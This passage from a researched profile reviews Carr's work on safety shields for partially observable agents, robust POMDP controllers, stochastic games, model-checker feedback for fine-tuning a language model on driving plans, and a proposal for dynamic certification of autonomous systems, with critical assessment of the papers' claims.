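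The shield contains a state estimator, which computes the belief support, so some of the benefit could come from this extra information. Carr and colleagues checked this by giving agents the belief support but no shield. This information helped less than the shield did, and the agents still took unsafe actions, because a state estimator summarises the past but does not work out where an action might lead. In Obstacle, a shielded agent that saw only the raw observations did far better than an unshielded agent that received the observations, the belief support and the list of actions a shield would allow.

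The results in Evade were weak. An agent moving at random reached the exit about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one. After training, the shield made only a small difference. It rarely blocked an action, and the collisions it did prevent were unlikely anyway. It also does not steer the agent towards the exit.

A shield can lower the reward. In Refuel, the agent needs some luck to reach the goal on one tank, and the shield makes it turn back to refuel whenever it might run out. When episodes were very short, an unshielded agent that took the risk often reached the goal in under 13 steps, while the shielded agent ran out of time.

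### Splitting a large model into parts

The second main objection to shielding is that it scales poorly. If $n$ states look the same, there are $2^n - 1$ possible belief supports among them, so each additional state roughly doubles the number. The solver avoids listing them all, but it still slows down sharply as the number of states grows. It took about 10 minutes on a 10×10 version of Obstacle, with 101 states, but did not finish on a 20×20 version, with 401 states, within the limit of about 28 hours.

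In their 2025 paper, Carr and colleagues split the model into smaller ones and compute a shield for each. Their worked example is Obstacle(8), an 8×8 grid with four possible starting cells and five traps. The agent can tell only whether it is on an ordinary cell, a trap or the target. Each move takes it one cell, or two if it slips. The authors divide the grid into quadrants and build the shield as follows:

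1. Each submodel contains one quadrant and the boundary states, which are the cells just outside it that the agent could reach in one move. Boundary states are "absorbing": once the agent enters one, the submodel treats it as staying there. What happens next is up to the neighbouring submodel.
2. A trap counts as a bad state in every submodel that contains it, including on the boundary. In a quadrant without the target, the boundary states on the way to the target quadrant serve as local targets.
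3. The solver computes a shield for each submodel. The submodels are independent, so this can run in parallel.
4. While the agent moves, every submodel receives the same actions and observations and tracks which of its own cells the agent could be in. Together these sets make up the full belief support.
5. The agent may take an action only if all the shields allow it. If it could be in either of two quadrants, the action has to be safe in both.

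For Obstacle(8), this reduces the number of states the solver has to handle at once from 65 to 37 and the total time from 18 seconds to 5.

The paper proves that the combined shield keeps the agent out of bad states. It also describes a procedure for reaching the target, but gives no proof for it. Two shields may have no allowed action in common. For example, if the agent could be in either of two quadrants, and one shield allows only "right" and the other only "down", the agent is stuck. The proof does not rule this out, because it only covers actions that all the shields allow.

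### Two orders of magnitude?

According to the 2025 paper, the method keeps agents safe in environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than other model-based approaches can handle, but the paper's results show a smaller gain. This table compares the largest model of each type that the solver could handle whole with the largest it could handle in parts. It includes only models whose full size is given in the paper.

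| Environment | States, solved whole | States, solved in parts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 257 | 401 | 1.6 |
| Refuel | 1,201 | 4,609 | 3.8 |
| Evade | 10,368 | 16,391 | 1.6 |
| Intercept | 9,690 | 49,235 | 5.1 |

The method also solved a 16×16 version of Evade, but the paper does not give its full size. If the number of states grows with the fourth power of the grid's side, roughly as in Navigation, this version has about 166,000 states. That would be 16 times as many as the largest version solved whole, or a little over one order of magnitude. Counting belief supports instead of states would give a factor far above 100, so that does not explain the paper's claimed factor of about 100 either.

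Splitting the models produced a clearer gain in speed. The computation ran four to seven times faster on the largest models that the solver could also handle whole.

Agents with the combined shield had no violations. During training, they succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield and 25% for agents with none. After training, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded in 95% of runs and the unshielded agent in 40%. The unshielded agent's violation counts, 3,153 and 1,023, are identical to those in the 2023 paper, although that study averaged over six gridworlds and this one has only four. The authors probably reused the old figures.

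They also chose every split by hand. For Evade and Intercept, they used 16 submodels, one for each combination of the agent's quadrant and the other robot's. They suggest that software could instead look for parts of the model with few connections between them, but they have not tried this.

Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) had already split a grid into rooms with absorbing states at the exits in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, which the 2025 paper does not cite. They used their shields for an agent that plans as it goes, not one that learns. Within a one-hour time limit, their method handled a version of Rocks with 1.2 million states, while the largest version solved without splitting had 4,157.

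Sheng and colleagues start from the room with the target and work backwards. An exit counts as a local target only if the next room's winning region already contains it, so they can prove that the agent can always still reach the target. They also show that splitting the grid into rooms can rule out safe routes. In one of their examples, the only safe route from a cell may go back and forth between two rooms. Each room is winning only if the other is, so the room-by-room method accepts neither, although a shield for the whole grid would allow the route.

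*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) instead computes winning regions while the agent is moving, and only for the next few steps. This avoids the large computation in advance, but the winning regions don't cover what happens after those steps.

### When a shield is too strict

Ignoring probabilities makes the model easier to build, but the shield then treats a one-in-a-million error the same as one that happens half the time. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) argue in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that this can make Carr's shield too conservative to use. They study agents that rely on a neural network to interpret what they see, such as an aircraft that follows a runway by camera. If the network occasionally confuses almost any position with any other, the belief support stays large and the shield may have to block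 nearly every action.

Their shield instead uses labelled data to estimate a range for how often the network makes each mistake. It allows an action if the probability that the action is safe stays above a chosen threshold for every error rate in the range. In their two-state example, the agent is in state 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. An observation that is more common in state 1 raises this to between 0.54 and 0.87. An action that is safe only in state 1 would then pass a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.6. Carr's shield would block it in either case, because state 2 is still possible.

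Scarbro and Mangal assume that the designer knows the exact probability of each transition, which Carr's shield does not require. Their guarantee also covers only a limited number of steps and allows some risk. The version of their method with a proof was too slow for their largest models, and the faster version, which samples possible beliefs, has no proof.

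## What else has he worked on, and what has he said about AI safety?

Carr's verification and shielding papers cover a single agent and require the designer to know at least which transitions are possible. His other papers add opponents or teammates, replace exact probabilities with ranges, or take plans from a language model. His only known contribution to policy is a co-written proposal on how to certify autonomous systems.

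### An opponent the agent cannot control

In *Safe Policies for Factored Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2021), Carr and colleagues study an agent that sees only part of the state and takes turns with an opponent that sees all of it. The agent should collect as much reward as possible but must never enter a bad state, whatever the opponent does. Finding a safe policy for such a game is EXPTIME-complete, and finding the best one is undecidable.

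Their main example is a delivery drone that works with a balloon. The drone has to visit a company's headquarters and then a building site, without knowing its exact position on the map. It can always see where the balloon is relative to itself, and it must stay within a fixed distance of the balloon without hitting it. The balloon can move freely.

The authors make use of the fact that the two goals depend on different information. Progress depends on the drone's place on the map, which the drone cannot fully see but the balloon cannot change. Safety depends on the relative position, which the drone always sees. They therefore solve the problem in two stages:

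1. They keep only the relative position. This leaves a small game in which the drone sees everything, and an optimisation program computes a "permissive policy", a list of the safe actions in each state.
2. They rule out all other actions, drop the balloon from the model and give the remaining POMDP to a standard solver, which looks for the fewest expected steps.

The permissive policy does the same job as the shields in Carr's later work, but it is much easier to compute here because the agent can see everything that matters for safety.

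On a 15×15 grid, the two stages took 823 seconds, while a single model containing both the drone and a randomly moving balloon took 6,943 seconds to solve. On a 25×25 grid, the two stages took 51 minutes, and the single model did not finish within the limit of about 28 hours.

The safety guarantee is sound as long as the drone looks up the allowed actions at every step. The authors also promise the best possible reward, but that does not follow in general. If the balloon hovers between the drone and its target, the drone has to wait or go round, so the number of steps depends on the balloon, which the second model leaves out. The reported figures fit this objection. On the 5×5 grid, the expected number of steps is 12.35 for both viewing distances tested, but 26.11 in the joint model.

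Carr and his co-authors also ran a test on a physical robot, which the RNN papers never did. The test was inspired by Ingenuity, the small helicopter that flew with NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. A wheeled robot explored seven "rooms" in search of valuable targets and had to recharge every five moves, while an opponent chose which of two charging stations was active. The permissive policy ruled out one target three moves from the active station because the round trip would have taken six moves. The robot physically drove, but its target sensor was simulated and gave the right answer 80% of the time.

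Carr and colleagues call their assumptions strong. A designer has to find the split by hand, and many tasks have no such split. For example, a car whose sensors cannot detect a pedestrian behind a parked van lacks information it needs to drive safely.

Carr also co-wrote two papers on urban air mobility, the use of small aircraft for short trips over cities. The 2019 paper covers traffic management in general, and the 2021 paper covers dividing control of the traffic among several controllers. Two more papers, from 2020 and 2022, cover distributed hypothesis testing, in which several agents pool their observations to decide which of several explanations is true. This is difficult because some agents may be faulty or hostile and send false reports, and the communication links between agents change over time.

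### Planning for the worst case

In their paper with Carr, Galesloot and colleagues use the name "robust POMDP" for a model with ranges in place of exact probabilities. A robust policy is one that performs well even under the least favourable probabilities in those ranges. If $J(\pi, T)$ is the expected cost of policy $\pi$ under transition probabilities $T$, and $\mathcal{T}$ contains every $T$ that fits the ranges, the goal is to find

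$$\min_{\pi} \; \sup_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \; J(\pi, T).$$

The corridor robot's two-node controller needs nine successful moves, so with slip probability $p$ it takes $9/(1-p)$ steps on average. If the designer knows only that $p$ lies between 0.05 and 0.2, the average lies between about 9.5 and 11.25 steps, so the controller meets the bound of 12 steps even in the worst case.

The worst case is obvious here, but it usually depends on the policy. Suppose a robot sometimes drifts sideways, and the chance that it drifts left rather than right is between 0.3 and 0.7. The worst value is 0.7 if the policy takes the robot past a pit on its left, and 0.3 if the pit is on its right.

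The method therefore alternates between the two sides:

1. Pick one POMDP within the ranges and compute a good approximate policy for it.
2. Train an RNN to imitate that policy, then group the network's memory values into clusters to get a finite-state controller.
3. Calculate the controller's worst-case cost over all the ranges.
4. Use a linear program to pick the fixed probabilities that are roughly the worst for this controller, and repeat with that POMDP.

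The method keeps the best controller from all the rounds. Training an RNN is unpredictable, so a round may not improve on the last. The third step does guarantee a limit on each controller's cost. This limit is conservative because it allows the probabilities to change from one step to the next.

In the 2024 preprint, the authors compared this with an optimisation method by Cubuktepe and colleagues that fixes the controller's memory size in advance. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the median worst-case cost over 20 runs was 103.30, against 116.03 for the older method. Even an agent that could see everything would have a worst-case cost of 94.24. On Evade, the two methods had almost equal costs, at 37.61 and 37.97.

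The older method did best on Intercept when it used three memory nodes. The authors suggest this is because Intercept rewards gathering information, and the policies their RNN imitates do this poorly. Carr's 2019 method had much the same weakness on RockSample. On Evade, some controllers trained without planning for the worst case did as well as those trained with it, or better.

A related 2024 paper by Tezzele, Carr and colleagues applies risk-aware planning to digital twins, which are computer models of particular machines that engineers update with sensor data.

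### Model checking as feedback for a language model

Carr was also one of seven authors of a paper that used a model checker to train a language model. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, worked with Llama2-7B, a small model that could write driving instructions but often broke traffic rules. The usual remedy is to have people compare pairs of answers and train the model on their preferences. The authors replaced these people with a program:

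1. They ask the model for the steps of a task, such as turning right at a traffic light, and collect several answers.
2. The model rewrites each answer in a fixed vocabulary of ten conditions, such as "car from left", and four actions: stop, go straight, turn left and turn right.
3. A program turns the rewritten steps into an automaton with one state per step.
4. The model checker NuSMV combines this automaton with a model of the junction and tests it against 15 traffic rules.
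5. For each pair of answers to the same question, the one that satisfies more rules becomes the preferred answer. About 3,000 such pairs go into direct preference optimization, a standard method that makes preferred answers more likely.

One of the rules is

$$\square\,\big(\text{turn right} \rightarrow \neg(\text{car from left} \vee \text{pedestrian at right})\big).$$

Before training, the model's plan was to check for cars from the left, then for pedestrians on the right, and then turn. NuSMV found a counterexample: while the car waits for a pedestrian, the light can turn red and another car can arrive from the left, but the plan doesn't include a second check. After training, the model wrote a plan to check for cars and pedestrians in the same step, which satisfied all the rules.

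Overall, the share of rules that the plans satisfied rose from 60% to about 90%, and it also rose on tasks not in the training data. In a driving simulator, the trained model's plans did better on all five rules tested there.

This result is weaker than the proofs in Carr's POMDP papers. The model checker can prove that a particular plan follows a rule, but the training only makes good plans more likely, so someone still has to check every new plan. People also have to write the rules and the models of the junctions. Scoring a plan by how many rules it follows treats all rules as equally important, so a plan that breaks one vital rule scores higher than a plan that breaks two minor ones. A car that never moves would satisfy all five rules tested in the simulator, so a high score on them does not mean the plan is useful.

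Yang and colleagues also argue that the guarantees carry over to real roads if the car's vision system is about as accurate there as in simulation. But similar accuracy is not enough, because the proof assumes that the system misses no pedestrians, and a system could miss one in twenty in both settings.

A version of the paper appeared at the MLSys conference in 2024, and the Austin group has continued this work without Carr. Neel Bhatt, one of the paper's lead authors, lists several follow-ups on a personal web page. One checks small robot programs separately and proves that any combination of those that pass is also safe, so nobody has to check the long programs built from them. Another, at MLSys in 2025, measures a robot's uncertainty about what it sees separately from its uncertainty about what to do. This raised task success by 5%. A third, RepV, trains a small network on plans that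 a model checker has labelled safe or unsafe, then uses the network to judge new plans. It predicts compliance up to 15% more accurately than earlier methods, but it doesn't prove that a plan complies.

### Public statements on AI safety

Web searches found no talk, interview, blog post or signed statement in which Carr discusses AI alignment, catastrophic risk from AI or AI regulation. His papers deal with safety in the engineering sense of keeping a particular machine out of specific bad states. They are not evidence of his views on how dangerous advanced AI is or what governments should do about it.

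Carr comes closest to a policy view in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, which he wrote with Georgios Bakirtzis, David Danks and Topcu for *Communications of the ACM* in 2023. They object to "static" certification, in which a system passes a fixed set of tests once, usually late in development. This suits a machine that stays the same, but a learning system changes and encounters situations nobody tested.

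They propose instead that regulators approve particular uses in particular contexts, and keep revising the list. A delivery drone might first get approval for an industrial park and only later for a city centre. Testing has three stages, and a system can move back as well as forward:

- **Early-phase testing** takes place in the laboratory, often on a formal model, before the machine exists.
- **Transitional testing** puts the system into difficult real or realistic situations under close control, to find out where it fails.
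- **Confirmatory testing** is supervised use within the approved contexts. It also looks for cases where the system works as designed but its users wanted something else.

The 2023 article compares this to the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Danks and Alex John London had already made the comparison in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), which proposed staged approval and monitoring for self-driving cars. The 2023 article adds formal methods. In its worked example, a drone that loses its wireless connection must land on the spot, possibly where a delivery robot is standing. The designers leave the probabilities of losing and regaining the connection as unknowns, and calculate how likely a safe delivery is for different values. They can then work out, before anyone builds the drone, where it could be allowed to fly.

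One weakness of the comparison with medicines is that pedestrians near a test vehicle, unlike patients in a drug trial, have not agreed to take part.

### Reactions and later developments

No published rebuttal of the proposal turned up, but several researchers describe how hard it would be to carry out. In The Daily Texan's *Engineering researchers explore new safety systems for autonomous vehicles* (2026), David Fridovich-Keil, an assistant professor in Topcu's department, said, "I think even what is possible is still an open question." *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), which cites the proposal, identifies the monitoring of systems that keep changing as a main challenge. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026) calls for research on how to link each safety claim to its evidence and the assumptions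 behind it. Without such links, nobody can tell which parts of a certificate a software update has made invalid.

Topcu now leads a larger research programme on this idea at Austin, with researchers from five other universities (Levy, 2026, *Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems*). They plan to study how safety guarantees weaken outside tested conditions, using shipboard firefighting and underwater mine clearance as test cases.

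Topcu has also made the argument in a debate about self-driving cars in Texas, where companies have needed a state permit since May 2026. The permits do not expire, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, but companies must report material changes within 30 days and the state can revoke a permit. In Axios' *Texas Testbed* (2026), Topcu called for certification that tracks vehicles' performance over time. A Waymo director replied that the company already has its own monitoring and safety framework. The disagreement is therefore more about who should monitor the cars than whether anyone should. The Center for Autonomy's *Axios News Feature* proposes that cities, state regulators and developers share their safety data.

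On 17 October 2026, South Korea's public broadcaster KBS aired a report on the Center for Autonomy's dynamic certification research, which the US Office of Naval Research supports. The center names Topcu and three other researchers in its item about the broadcast, but not Carr. Levy does not list him on the new project's team either.
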